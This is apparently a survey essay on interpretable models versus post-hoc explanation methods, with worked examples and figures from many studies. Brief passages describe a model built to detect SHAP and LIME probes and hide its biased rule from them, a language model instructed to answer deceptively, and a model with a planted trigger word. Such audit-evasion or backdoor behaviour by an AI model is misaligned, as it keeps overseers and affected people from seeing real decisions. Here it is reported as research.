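In one case, a rebuilt program looked wrong but behaved correctly. The original program put training workers first, whereas the rebuilt one seemed to let other tasks use up the resources before then. But the policy trains its workers at the start of the game, when the player can't yet carry out those other tasks or lacks the resources for them. The programs therefore differed only in states that never occurred, and a reader who compared only their instructions would have overestimated the importance of the difference.

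It remains unclear how well people can read these programs. Bashir and colleagues observed that researchers had usually presented a few examples and claimed they were interpretable, without testing this systematically. Hu and colleagues leave studies with human readers to future work, and so does *DiPRL* (2026), another method for learning programmatic policies. Kohler and colleagues compared about 40,000 policies by their size and the time a computer needs to run them, as stand-ins for the effort of following a policy by hand. These measures can't show whether a reader would identify the important features correctly.

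Kohler and colleagues also cite user studies in which people found ordinary decision trees easier to understand than models with equations, including linear models and oblique trees, which test a weighted sum at each branch. Bashir and colleagues think that oblique trees are probably interpretable when they are small and have few inputs, but not when they are deep and have many. ProRL's program is an oblique tree with two conditions and five features, so it is about as easy to understand as an oblique tree can be, but readers still can't tell from its coefficients how often it uses MWR.

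## When the readable part is not the whole system

ProRL's program is the entire scheduler and does not imitate a neural network, so reading it shows how the scheduler makes its decisions. Many other readable models are copies of an unreadable model or only one stage of a larger system, so a reader can understand them correctly and still be wrong about how the full system behaves.

### Training a tree to imitate a network

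The simplest way to train a readable surrogate for a neural-network policy, called behaviour cloning, is to fit a tree to the network's actions in the states that the network visits. But once the tree makes a mistake, it may reach states that the network never visited, where it has no examples to follow. A method called DAgger corrects this:

1. Run the network and record each state and action.
2. Fit a tree to the records.
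3. Run the tree, and record what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches.
4. Add these records to the others, fit a new tree, and repeat from step 3.

A variant, Q-DAgger, gives more weight to states where the worst action would lose a lot of reward. Kohler and colleagues used all three methods to produce their 40,000 policies. The students almost always matched the networks on simple control tasks, but on average did worse than the networks on simulated robots and Atari games.

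*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, which trains trees in this way and converts them into Python programs. Each condition tests one feature or the difference between two. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games. This comparison divides the program's reward by the network's, so it measures how well the program plays but not whether it relies on the same features as the network.

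In Pong, the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle are 99.9 per cent correlated. One of the six tests in INTERPRETER's program uses the opponent's position, so the program may fail if the opponent stops following the ball. Editing the program to use the ball's position instead fixed this without harming play in the ordinary game. But we can't learn from the program whether the network has the same weakness, because a tree could imitate the network about equally well using either position. To find out, someone would have to run the network against an opponent that stands still.

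Even when a program always agrees with the original it imitates, the two may use different features. INTERPRETER also imitated a human expert's rule for fertilising maize, and its program chose the same amount as the expert every time. The paper describes the expert's rule as applying set amounts 39, 45 and 80 days after planting, but the program's conditions also involve nitrogen, grain weight and biomass. These change as the crop grows, so they can stand in for the date.

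### High agreement with different features

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, measured the difference in feature use. Their network manages a simulated power grid by choosing among 219 ways of switching its connections. They recorded its choices in states where at least one line was above 85 per cent of its limit, then fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves to those choices. In test states, the tree picked the network's preferred action 78.3 per cent of the time, and one of the network's top three 99.9 per cent of the time.

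According to permutation importance, the network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree relied mainly on how the grid's elements were connected. Dmitruka and Freivalds recorded only states with a heavily loaded line, which limited how much loading could vary and may have contributed to the difference. They also caution that permutation importance is hard to interpret when features are correlated.

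The agreement figures are less impressive than they look. One leaf of the tree covers 89.6 per cent of the samples and assigns them all the same action. If the test states are similar, a policy that always took this action would differ from the tree in only about 10 per cent of them, so it would agree with the network at least 68 per cent of the time without using any features.

The tree also kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 trials, compared with 37 for its teacher network. A direct reading of the tree describes the controller in use if an operator installs the tree, but it points to the wrong features if the operator keeps the network and uses the tree to explain it.

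Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, found a similar gap between language models. Researchers often study a model whose internals are public, hoping to learn about one whose internals are not. Chlenski and colleagues gave 11 models the same yes-or-no questions about short passages. Across all pairs of models, the median squared correlation between log-odds was 0.718. When they deleted one sentence at a time and compared the resulting changes in log-odds, the median was only 0.451.

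Some of the agreement on predictions arose because both models tended to answer correctly. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the squared correlation was 0.66 over all questions, but 0.42 and 0.35 when the questions were split into two groups by their correct answer. When both models in a pair answered correctly, the gap between the two kinds of agreement could reverse.

A surrogate can also match a model's outputs very closely and still leave something out. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra write formulas to imitate 32 models that it could only query, all of which predict outcomes after a stroke. The formulas reproduced an average of 97.6 per cent of the variance in the models' log-odds, but only 94.1 per cent for neural networks.

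Liu and Yang planted flaws in 24 of the models. One kind of flaw lowered the log-odds by 1 for a subgroup of between 6 and 13 per cent of patients. For a subgroup of 6 per cent, this shift has a variance of 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.056. If the model's log-odds had a variance of 2.25, a surrogate that missed only the flaw would still reproduce 97.5 per cent of that variance. A reader of that surrogate would underestimate the importance of the features that define the subgroup. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but it reported problems in a separate list, so the match between formula and model did not reveal them.

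The formulas were also long, with a median of 128 terms. An analyst's version with 42 terms reproduced 95.9 per cent of the variance, so gaining the last few points of agreement made the formulas considerably harder to read. A simple surrogate may also omit what makes the original model useful. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports linear surrogates that closely matched a network but predicted the real outcomes worse than the network did, and sometimes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

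### Readable weights on concept scores

In some models, only the later stage is readable. In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network first turns an image into scores for named concepts, such as "black wings" for a bird. A second model, often linear, then predicts the label from these scores. Anyone can read the second model's coefficients, but the scores may contain information beyond the concepts they are named for, which researchers call concept leakage.

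Suppose a network scores photographs of machines for "worn belt", and a linear formula uses the score to predict late orders. Late orders come from old machines and are unrelated to worn belts, but the network scores old machines slightly higher.

| Belt | Order | Share of cases | Score for "worn belt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | On time | 25% | 0.1 |
| Good | Late | 25% | 0.3 |
| Worn | On time | 25% | 0.7 |
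| Worn | Late | 25% | 0.9 |

The concept score can mislead even though a cut-off of 0.5 identifies every worn belt. Its covariance with lateness is 0.05 and its variance is 0.10, so the best linear formula gives it a coefficient of 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5. A worn belt raises the score by 0.6, which raises the predicted chance of lateness by 30 percentage points. If a manager replaced the belts because of this formula, the predicted chance of lateness would fall, but just as many orders would be late.

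*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines leakage using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Task leakage occurs when a concept's score carries more information about the label than the true concept does. In the example, the true state of the belt carries no information about whether the order is late, but the exact score reveals it. Inter-concept leakage occurs when a concept's score carries more information about another concept than the true concept does.

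*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes a measure that averages this extra information over all the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies the measure to four designs. A standard concept bottleneck had a task leakage of 0.052, and the leakiest design, ProbCBM, had 0.108. ECBM had only 0.002, because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore doesn't guarantee that the concepts explain the prediction.

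*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a more practical test. One simple classifier is trained to predict the label from the true values of the concepts least related to it, and another from the network's scores for the same concepts. If the second classifier does better, the scores must contain information about the label that the true values don't.

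Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful, although most researchers in the field want to eliminate it. Lists of concepts are rarely complete, and if nobody has labelled "scales", a model without leakage can't recognise reptiles accurately. In his view, a leaky model is acceptable if its predictions still improve when an expert corrects its concept scores. Some designs add unnamed inputs to the second stage to carry whatever the concepts miss.

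This is a good argument for tolerating leakage in a model whose users want accurate predictions that they can correct. It doesn't justify reading the coefficients as measures of importance. The coefficient of 0.5 in the example correctly describes the effect of changing the score, but it isn't evidence that belts matter to lateness.

### Linear probes

Researchers also fit models with readable weights to a network's internal activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict some property from these activations, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, later layers may never use it. The probe's weights describe the probe, a separate model that plays no part in the network's output.

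In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested how well a probe's weights identify what a network uses. They told the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and used an existing probe for truth. With a sparse autoencoder, they split the model's activations into 16,384 simpler components. They ranked these by alignment with the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in them. Only 12 components were in the top 100 of both rankings.

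Removing components that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing components that only the probe ranked highly flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent.

The comparison somewhat favours the shared components, because Tiwari and colleagues selected them partly for their effect on the answer. The gap was also smaller when they chose the components using half of the statements and tested them on the other half (12.2 per cent for shared components and 8.5 per cent for those that only the probe ranked highly).

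Part of the problem is that ranking components by alignment, like ranking a linear model's features by raw coefficients, ignores how active each component is in practice. Removing components chosen for both alignment and activity flipped 17.6 per cent of answers, compared with 6.1 per cent for components chosen for alignment alone.

### Coefficients generated for each case

A third kind of system produces a new linear formula for every case. Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, train a neural network whose output is a set of coefficients. The system multiplies these by the features of the same case to get its prediction:

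output = w0(x) + w1(x) × x1 + … + wn(x) × xn

Here each coefficient in w(x) depends on the whole input x, and feature j contributes wj(x) × xj. Unlike LIME's surrogate, this formula produces the prediction itself, so the contributions add up to it exactly.

Unlike the coefficients of an ordinary linear model, these don't show how the output changes when a feature does, because changing a feature changes the coefficients too. By the product rule, the change in the output per unit of feature k is

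wk(x) + [change in w0 per unit of xk] + sum over j of xj × [change in wj per unit of xk]

A reader sees only the first term. The others depend on the network that generates the coefficients, and they can be much larger.

Suppose the predicted delay is queue length × busy share. With 32 jobs waiting and 90 per cent of machines busy, that gives 28.8 minutes. Two networks could generate different coefficients for this same function:

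| | Coefficient of queue | Coefficient of busy share | Contribution of queue | Contribution of busy share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.9 (the busy share) | 0 | 28.8 | 0 |
| Network B | 0 | 32 (the queue) | 0 | 28.8 |

Both formulas are exact, and the two networks give the same prediction for every input. Network A gives the busy share a coefficient of 0, but raising the share from 0.9 to 1 still raises the prediction by 3.2 minutes, because the queue's coefficient also rises from 0.9 to 1. In the product rule, the visible term for the busy share is 0 and the hidden term is 32 × 1 = 32 minutes per unit.

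Kadra and colleagues penalise large coefficients during training, which narrows the choice between such formulas but doesn't remove the hidden terms. They also measured how well one case's coefficients work for its neighbours. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, the full system classified every point correctly. When they froze the coefficients for one point and used them on the 10 nearest points of each class, accuracy was 84 per cent, and it fell to 77 per cent with 200 neighbours.

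Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, fit the coefficients for each case instead of having a network output them. Their method, TICL³, relies on a tabular foundation model, a network that can make predictions for a new table from labelled examples without further training. It works as follows:

1. Fit one linear model to the foundation model's predictions for the whole dataset.
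2. For a new case, find the 400 training cases that the foundation model represents most similarly.
3. Fit a second linear model to the errors that the first one makes on those 400 cases.
4. Add the two sets of coefficients, and use the sum to predict the new case.

The method was 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points less accurate than the foundation model on four collections of datasets. For each class, its contributions and a baseline add up exactly to a score, but not to the final probability, because the method clips and rescales the scores. The baseline also differs from case to case, so the contributions alone can't explain why two cases get different scores.

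Eisenberg and colleagues compared these contributions with post-hoc explanations of the same predictor. For each method, they trained a simple classifier on only the features it ranked highest and measured how well the classifier reproduced the predictor's decisions. The agreement score was 0.886 for TICL³'s own contributions, 0.813 for LIME and 0.708 for KernelSHAP, a sampling-based version of SHAP. The best post-hoc method, integrated gradients applied to a surrogate, scored 0.861.

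This measure partly reflects how simple the model is. In a separate comparison, using only the shared linear model from step 1 raised agreement from 88.8 to 95.4 per cent but lowered accuracy from 89.9 to 76.1 per cent.

The saving in time is clearer, at least for small jobs. Predicting and explaining 50 cases took 1.35 seconds with TICL³ and 42.44 seconds with the fastest post-hoc alternative. Nearly all of the difference comes from training the alternative's explainer, which takes at least 41 seconds per dataset. After that, both take about 0.027 seconds per case, so for 10,000 cases the totals would be roughly 270 and 311 seconds. LIME and KernelSHAP have no explainer to train, but took about 15 and 54 seconds per case.

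Eisenberg and colleagues warn that the system may still use a feature whose coefficient is zero. The feature may help determine which 400 cases the method retrieves, and so affect every other coefficient. A faster variant of their method, which blends linear models prepared in advance, is an extreme example. In 43.8 per cent of real cases, all its coefficients for the predicted class were zero. The predictions in those cases still varied, but only through the choice of models to blend and their constants.

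### Language models with a readable layer

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, apply the idea of a concept bottleneck to a language model with eight billion parameters, Steerling-8B. They labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts, from broad themes to narrow technical topics. Just before the output, the model represents its internal state as a sum of concepts and a remainder. The score of each possible next token, a word or part of one, is then

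score = sum of the concepts' contributions + residual

The design guarantees that this sum is exact and that a reader can calculate, without rerunning the model, how turning a concept down would change the score. It also guarantees a way to represent a missing word. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in masked words, so a mask gives it no information about the word while still being an input of the kind it was trained on.

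Madsen and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods can't guarantee either property for an ordinary model, because its training didn't require either one. They cite the known weaknesses of probes, gradients and SHAP's artificial inputs, and point out that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different components. They accept that any of these methods may succeed in a particular case.

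An exact sum is easy to get because the last step of most language models is linear. Any split of the state just before that step into parts and a remainder gives contributions that add up exactly, even a split made after training by a sparse autoencoder. Steerling-8B differs in that it learned to make its predictions through parts that people had named in advance, with penalties to keep the remainder small. The loss in performance was modest, with the model scoring within about 10 per cent of the average of similar-sized models that used between 2 and 16 times as much computing power in training.

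A concept's name may not cover everything the concept encodes. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The calculated effect of turning it down would be correct, but a reader wouldn't know that the change also removed information about gender. Madsen and colleagues train the model to keep concepts close to their labels, which reduces such leakage but doesn't rule it out. They also state that their guarantees cover specific questions and don't make the whole model understandable.

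The sum begins with the concepts' strengths, which a conventional network computes from the text. To find out which words mattered, an analyst still has to mask them and rerun the model. The trained mask makes each test more meaningful, but it doesn't make the effects of separate words add up. If a passage gives the same fact twice, masking either mention alone may change almost nothing, while masking both changes the answer.

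## How direct readings and post-hoc scores compare in tests

With a readable model, an analyst can check post-hoc methods against a known answer. The analyst calculates each feature's importance from the model's own terms, runs a post-hoc method on the same model as if it were a black box, and compares the two rankings. Bin Tareaf and colleagues did this in September 2026 with the explainable boosting machine (EBM) from their survey-based heart-attack study.

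They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They applied LIME and the sampling-based KernelSHAP to the EBM. They also applied TreeSHAP, which calculates Shapley values from the structure of decision trees without sampling, to an XGBoost model.

| Method | Model explained | Samples | Kendall's tau | Pairs in opposite order |
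|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | EBM | 25 | 0.724 | 14% |
| KernelSHAP | EBM | 500 | 0.870 | 7% |
| LIME | EBM | Any number | 0.626 | 19% |
| TreeSHAP | XGBoost | 10,000 | 0.884 | 6% |

Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that a post-hoc explanation is only an estimate, whereas importance scores can be read exactly from the EBM. This is true, but the gaps in the table have different causes, and some are not errors.

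KernelSHAP's improvement from 0.724 to 0.870 must come from lower estimation error, because the model and the definition of importance stayed the same. The samples are probably the respondents whose explanations the researchers averaged. Suppose 5 per cent of respondents have a disease that adds 1.5 to the log-odds. Relative to the average across all respondents, the disease contributes 1.425 for people who have it and −0.075 for everyone else, so its mean absolute contribution is 0.14. A random sample of 25 people has a 28 per cent chance of including nobody with the disease, which lowers the mean absolute contribution to 0.075. It has a 13 per cent chance of including three or more people with the disease, which raises the figure to at least about 0.24. Reading the same 25 people's contributions directly from the EBM would give the same wrong averages, so this part of the error comes from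 the small sample and not from SHAP.

The gap that remains at 500 samples is probably still partly noise, but interactions could also contribute, and it is harder to tell how much comes from each. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the most common SHAP packages use independent replacement. Exact Shapley values would then differ from the EBM's contributions only because they split each interaction between its two features. If the exact ranking covered only main effects, even exact Shapley values would disagree with it about some pairs of features. The researchers could have separated the two causes by calculating exact Shapley values from the EBM's curves and interaction tables, then comparing them with both rankings.

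More samples did not help LIME, which suggests that noise was not the main problem. For a yes-or-no feature, LIME's score is roughly the effect of switching the answer, however rare a "yes" is. The disease in the example would score about 1.5 for everyone, whether or not they have it. A feature that half of all respondents have and that adds 0.4 to the log-odds would score about 0.4. The EBM ranks these two features in the opposite order, with an importance of 0.14 for the disease and 0.2 for the common feature. The survey covers many diseases that most people don't have, so LIME's definition of importance could account for much of its disagreement with the EBM.

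The study also reports that LIME misidentified roughly half of the ten strongest features, but its own figures imply that LIME missed about four. The overlap between the two top-ten lists, measured as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.45. Two lists that share six features would score 6/14, or 0.43.

TreeSHAP's figure is for XGBoost rather than the EBM. The two models were equally accurate, and the tree-based models' predictions had correlations of 0.986 to 0.991 with the EBM's, but the models can still use the features differently, so TreeSHAP could describe XGBoost perfectly and still score below 1 in this test.

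### When the decisive feature has a Shapley value of zero

Estimation error shrinks with more computation, but Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) argue in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* that even exact Shapley values can be misleading. One of their examples is a small decision tree with three features, where x1 and x2 are 0 or 1, x3 is 0, 1 or 2, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

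- If x1 is 1, the output is 1.
- If x1 is 0, the output is 0 for four of the six combinations. It is 4 for one combination with x2 = 0, and 7 for one with x2 = 1. In both of these, x3 is 0 or 1.

The case to explain is x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x3 = 2, for which the output is 1. The first feature guarantees this output on its own, so no change to the other two can alter it. To get the Shapley values, we need the expected output for each set of known features:

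- nothing known: (6 × 1 + 4 + 7) / 12 = 17/12
- x2 known: (3 × 1 + 7) / 6 = 20/12
- x3 known, with or without x2: half the possible outputs are 1 and half are 0, so 6/12
- x1 known, with or without the others: 12/12

The next table shows how much each feature changes the expected output, in twelfths, for each order in which the features can be revealed.

| Order | Change from x1 | Change from x2 | Change from x3 |
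|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| x1, x3, x2 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| x2, x1, x3 | −8 | +3 | 0 |
| x2, x3, x1 | +6 | +3 | −14 |
| x3, x1, x2 | +6 | 0 | −11 |
| x3, x2, x1 | +6 | 0 | −11 |
| Total | 0 | +6 | −36 |

Dividing the totals by six, the number of orders, and by twelve gives Shapley values of 0 for x1, 0.083 for x2 and −0.5 for x3. The value for x1 is zero because its effects in different orders cancel. If x1 comes before x3, it rules out the high outputs and lowers the expectation. If x3 comes first, the high outputs are already impossible, so x1 rules out only the zeros and raises the expectation.

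One weakness of this example is that it averages class labels, which makes little sense. If the classes labelled 4 and 7 were labelled 2 and 3 instead, the Shapley values would be 0.28, 0.03 and −0.22, and x1 would rank first. Analysts can avoid the problem by applying SHAP to a class probability. In this tree, the probability of class 1 depends only on x1, so x1 would get 0.5 and the other features zero.

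Some counterexamples remain. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a regression tree with two binary features. The output is 1 whenever x1 is 1. When x1 is 0, the output is 1.5 if x2 is 1 and −0.5 if x2 is 0. When both features are 1, x1 alone guarantees the output, but its Shapley value is zero because revealing x1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1 if it comes first and lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if it comes second. The Shapley value of x2 is 0.25. The 2026 paper constructs continuous functions with the same property.

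A defender of SHAP can reply that Shapley values explain why the output differs from the average output, not what guarantees it. In the second tree, the prediction exceeds the average by 0.25, and someone who doesn't know x1 should expect a higher output after learning that x2 is 1. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, reject this reply because people have justified SHAP by claiming that a feature without influence gets a score of zero and that any effect a feature has will show up in its score. The reply defends the mathematics, but not the way many people read a SHAP chart. A person who wants a different prediction has to change x1, but would probably overlook it because its score is zero.

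Huang and Marques-Silva also looked for such problems in published trees. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which nothing can be dropped. They counted the cases in which an irrelevant feature had a larger score than a relevant one. This happened in 19.7 per cent of cases for a tree adapted from research on diagnosing meningitis and 16.8 per cent for a textbook tree. For five decision diagrams, which are similar to trees but more compact, the share ranged from 11.5 to 33.3 per cent.

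Many of these errors may be minor. One case from the meningitis tree had two irreducible sufficient sets of features, {1, 4} and {1, 5}. SHAP correctly ranked feature 1 first, with a score of 0.357, but gave −0.143 to feature 2, which is irrelevant, and only 0.045 each to features 4 and 5. These scores would not have misled a reader interested only in the most important feature.

### Shapley values based on sufficient sets

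Létoffé and colleagues propose to keep Shapley's formula but change the quantity that it divides among the features. In place of the expected output, they use

v(S) = 1 if the features in S are a sufficient set, and 0 otherwise

In both trees, a set is sufficient exactly when it contains x1, so x1 gets a corrected score of 1 and the other features get 0. The score can also divide credit among several features. Take the earlier rule "accept if 1 + 3a − b − c > 0" and a refusal with a = 0 and b = c = 1. The refusal is guaranteed once a and either b or c are known. In four of the six orders, a completes a sufficient set, while b and c each complete one in a single order. The scores for a, b and c are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

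A corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant, and renaming the classes cannot change it. But it discards information that an ordinary Shapley value includes. It is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. It also treats a set of features that leads to the prediction in 999 cases out of 1,000 the same as a set that reveals nothing. The 2024 paper proves that computing corrected scores is NP-hard for some kinds of logical circuit for which ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute.

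As a compromise, the same paper tests running the ordinary SHAP software on a yes-or-no version of the model, which outputs 1 if the prediction matches the one to be explained and 0 otherwise. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of the 112 possible cases across six small trees, and the modified version never did. This is encouraging but not a guarantee, since Huang and Marques-Silva had already found similar problems in models with yes-or-no outputs.

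*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) introduced nuSHAP, a program that estimates the corrected scores. The 2026 paper compares nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that gives most weight to the top three features and equals 1 for a perfect match. The average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree on the iris flower data, between 0.31 and 0.37 for a logistic regression on census data, and zero for a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that the two programs are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong given the iris result.

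The programs estimate different quantities, so low overlap also doesn't show which one is wrong. In these tests, nuSHAP used sampled inputs instead of analysing the whole model. It counted a set of features as sufficient if every sampled input that matched the explained input on those features had the same prediction. With hundreds of pixels, a sample may contain no other input that matches the image on a given set of pixels, and the set then counts as sufficient by default.

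### Benchmarks with known formulas

The screening study read importance scores from a trained model. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) instead set the weights of small neural networks by hand, so that each network computes a known formula. They then measured the mean squared difference between each method's scores and the expected ones.

| Method | Weighted sum | Conflicting features | Logical "and" |
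|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.355 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.010 |

All four methods recovered the weighted sum, which a person could also have read from the formula. Errors appeared when features interacted. In the "conflicting features" networks, one feature can cancel another's effect, much as a recent dose of a fever drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. The cancellation also pushes the gradients inside the network to zero, so gradient methods assign no importance to either feature.

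KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling both estimate the same quantity, so most of the large gap between them must be estimation error. KernelSHAP fits a linear surrogate whose coefficients converge to the exact Shapley values with enough samples, even for non-linear models. More samples would therefore probably have helped, although Lee and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP does badly because it fits a linear surrogate to a non-linear model.

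The benchmark also exposed a fault in a popular software library. In one network, some inputs add the same amount to the score of every class, so they cannot affect the predicted probabilities. The library's version of DeepLIFT, a method that traces contributions backwards through a network, gave these inputs large attribution scores, with an average error of 62.9. The library had a normalisation step in the wrong place, and the error fell to zero after Lee and colleagues corrected it.

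Even for a linear model, the expected answer depends on how importance is defined. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that one general family of attribution methods can return either the coefficient or the coefficient times the feature's value, depending on how the method is set up. Benchmarks also use different reference values. Lee and colleagues mostly measure from zero, while *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a paper on a gradient-based method, measures from the average. If a feature has a coefficient of 2 and both its value and its average are 3, its score is 6 in the first benchmark and 0 in the second, so a method that was perfect on one would fail the other. The suppressor tests by Wilming and colleagues depart further from the coefficient, because their expected answer depends on a feature's association with the target.

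The formula that generated the data may also differ from what a trained model learned. In the linear test in *AGOP-IxG*, five of 20 features determine the class, and the expected scores come from their true coefficients. The network classified about 921 of 1,000 test cases correctly. The paper leaves out the misclassified cases, but the network may not have followed the formula exactly in the rest either. If it didn't, a method that described the network accurately would be rated lower for differing from the formula. Lee and colleagues likewise found that scores were usually further from the expected answer for trained networks than for networks they had built by hand.

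*CAS* (2026), a paper on causal attribution, isolates this problem. It simulates outcomes from known equations with three yes-or-no treatments, then calculates Shapley values from all eight combinations of treatments, once with the true equations and once with a random forest's estimates of the outcomes. Since neither calculation samples the combinations, any difference between the two sets of values comes from the forest's errors.

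Disagreement between methods is weak evidence that any of them is wrong. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace such disagreement largely to choices that users rarely see, such as the reference value and how a method removes a feature.

### Impossible inputs and deceptive models

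Some errors in post-hoc attribution come from the artificial inputs the methods create. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives an example with three features: a person's gender, whether their credit is good, and whether they failed a credit check. Nobody with good credit can fail the check, but independent replacement fills in the two credit features separately, so its averages include people with good credit who failed. The decision rule in the example has no output for such people, so the Shapley values are undefined. Real software would usually return a number anyway, without warning.

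Setting features by hand, as in causal Shapley values, does not always solve this. To explain the decision about Bob, who failed the check, the causal method fixes "failed" and draws his credit at random, which recreates the impossible person who has good credit but failed the check. Permutation importance has the same problem. If 70 per cent of people have good credit and 10 per cent fail the check, shuffling the check results makes about 7 per cent of the records impossible.

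A surrogate can also be wrong about the case it is supposed to explain. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) found that LIME's linear formula systematically failed to reproduce the model's output for that case, and they propose surrogates that must match it. For example, if a model sets a loan's interest rate at 8 per cent, such a surrogate might attribute −3 points to a low debt ratio and +11 to a short credit history, which add up to 8. LIME sometimes fitted the surrounding artificial cases better because it did not have to meet this constraint. An analyst can check for this error by putting the case into the surrogate and comparing the result with the model's output.

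Someone who wants to hide a model's behaviour can also exploit artificial inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* with a deceptive model in three parts:

1. A detector estimates whether an input is a real case or an artificial one from an explanation method.
2. If the input looks real, a biased rule decides, for example by race.
3. If the input looks artificial, a harmless rule decides instead.

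The model discriminates against nearly all real applicants, but LIME and SHAP mostly sample outputs of its harmless rule. In tests on real datasets, including records of criminal defendants, the deceptive models led both methods to produce innocent-looking explanations. Anyone who could read the whole program would see the detector and the biased rule. But a readable model can still hide bias, for example by giving race a coefficient of zero and using a close proxy such as the applicant's neighbourhood.

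### Where post-hoc methods do better

A model can be too large to read directly even when its full structure is available. An ensemble of 500 trees with six levels of tests can have 32,000 leaves, and each prediction adds up 500 of them. A person can follow any one tree but can't combine them all by eye, whereas TreeSHAP can calculate every feature's contribution to the total. Logical analysis is less helpful here because finding a smallest sufficient set is thought to be even harder for a random forest than for a single tree, according to results that Koriche and colleagues cite.

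A long program can also be hard to interpret by reading it. When Bashir and colleagues added useless lines to game-playing programs, GPT-4's explanations became much less reliable. Deleting one line at a time and replaying the same games would show which lines affected the results. This post-hoc test works even if nobody understands the program, but it can miss two lines that do the same job.

Some models have no readable form. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. Deleting each part of the prompt in turn and observing the output assigned all of the importance to the trigger. Shapley value sampling assigned it 67 per cent, and integrated gradients only 4 per cent. In a second version of the model, which responded less reliably to the trigger, the best method assigned it only 8 per cent.

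Retraining can also show how much a feature matters to a whole class of models. The heart-attack study began with 39 features, including whether a person had ever been diagnosed with angina and whether they had ever had a chest scan. These often follow heart disease rather than precede it, so they do little to help find undiagnosed cases. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed both features and retrained ten different models, every model's AUC fell by 0.049 to 0.051. An analyst couldn't learn the size of this drop from the EBM's curves, because other features might have made up for the loss.

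How long such tests take depends on the model. The EBM scored 88,413 respondents in 0.1 seconds, so shuffling each of the remaining 37 features once would take about four seconds of scoring. TabICL, a foundation model for tables, needed 1,154 seconds to score the same people, so the same test would take almost 12 hours. Reading the EBM directly avoids these extra runs, but this saves only a few seconds. Post-hoc tests take longest for models like TabICL, which nobody can read directly.

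### How well people read transparent models

These comparisons assume that people read the model without mistakes. The best-known test of that assumption is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021) by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model had either two features or eight, and its coefficients were either shown or hidden. Its predictions were the same in every version.

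Participants who could see the two-feature model's coefficients were better at predicting its output for a new apartment. But seeing the coefficients did not lead people to follow the model more closely when its predictions were good, and it made them worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. One such mistake involved an apartment with an unusual number of bathrooms for its size. The researchers think the extra information may have distracted people from the apartment's odd features.

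People in the study could work out what a very small model would do, which supports direct reading for that narrow purpose. Participants did not rank the features by importance, so the study can't show whether they would have confused a large coefficient with a large influence. It also did not compare the coefficients with SHAP or LIME.

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use two tools, the curves of an additive model and the charts of the SHAP software, through sessions with 11 people and a survey of 197. Many participants trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. They made mistakes even with the additive model's curves, which are exact, and even though reading such charts was part of their job.

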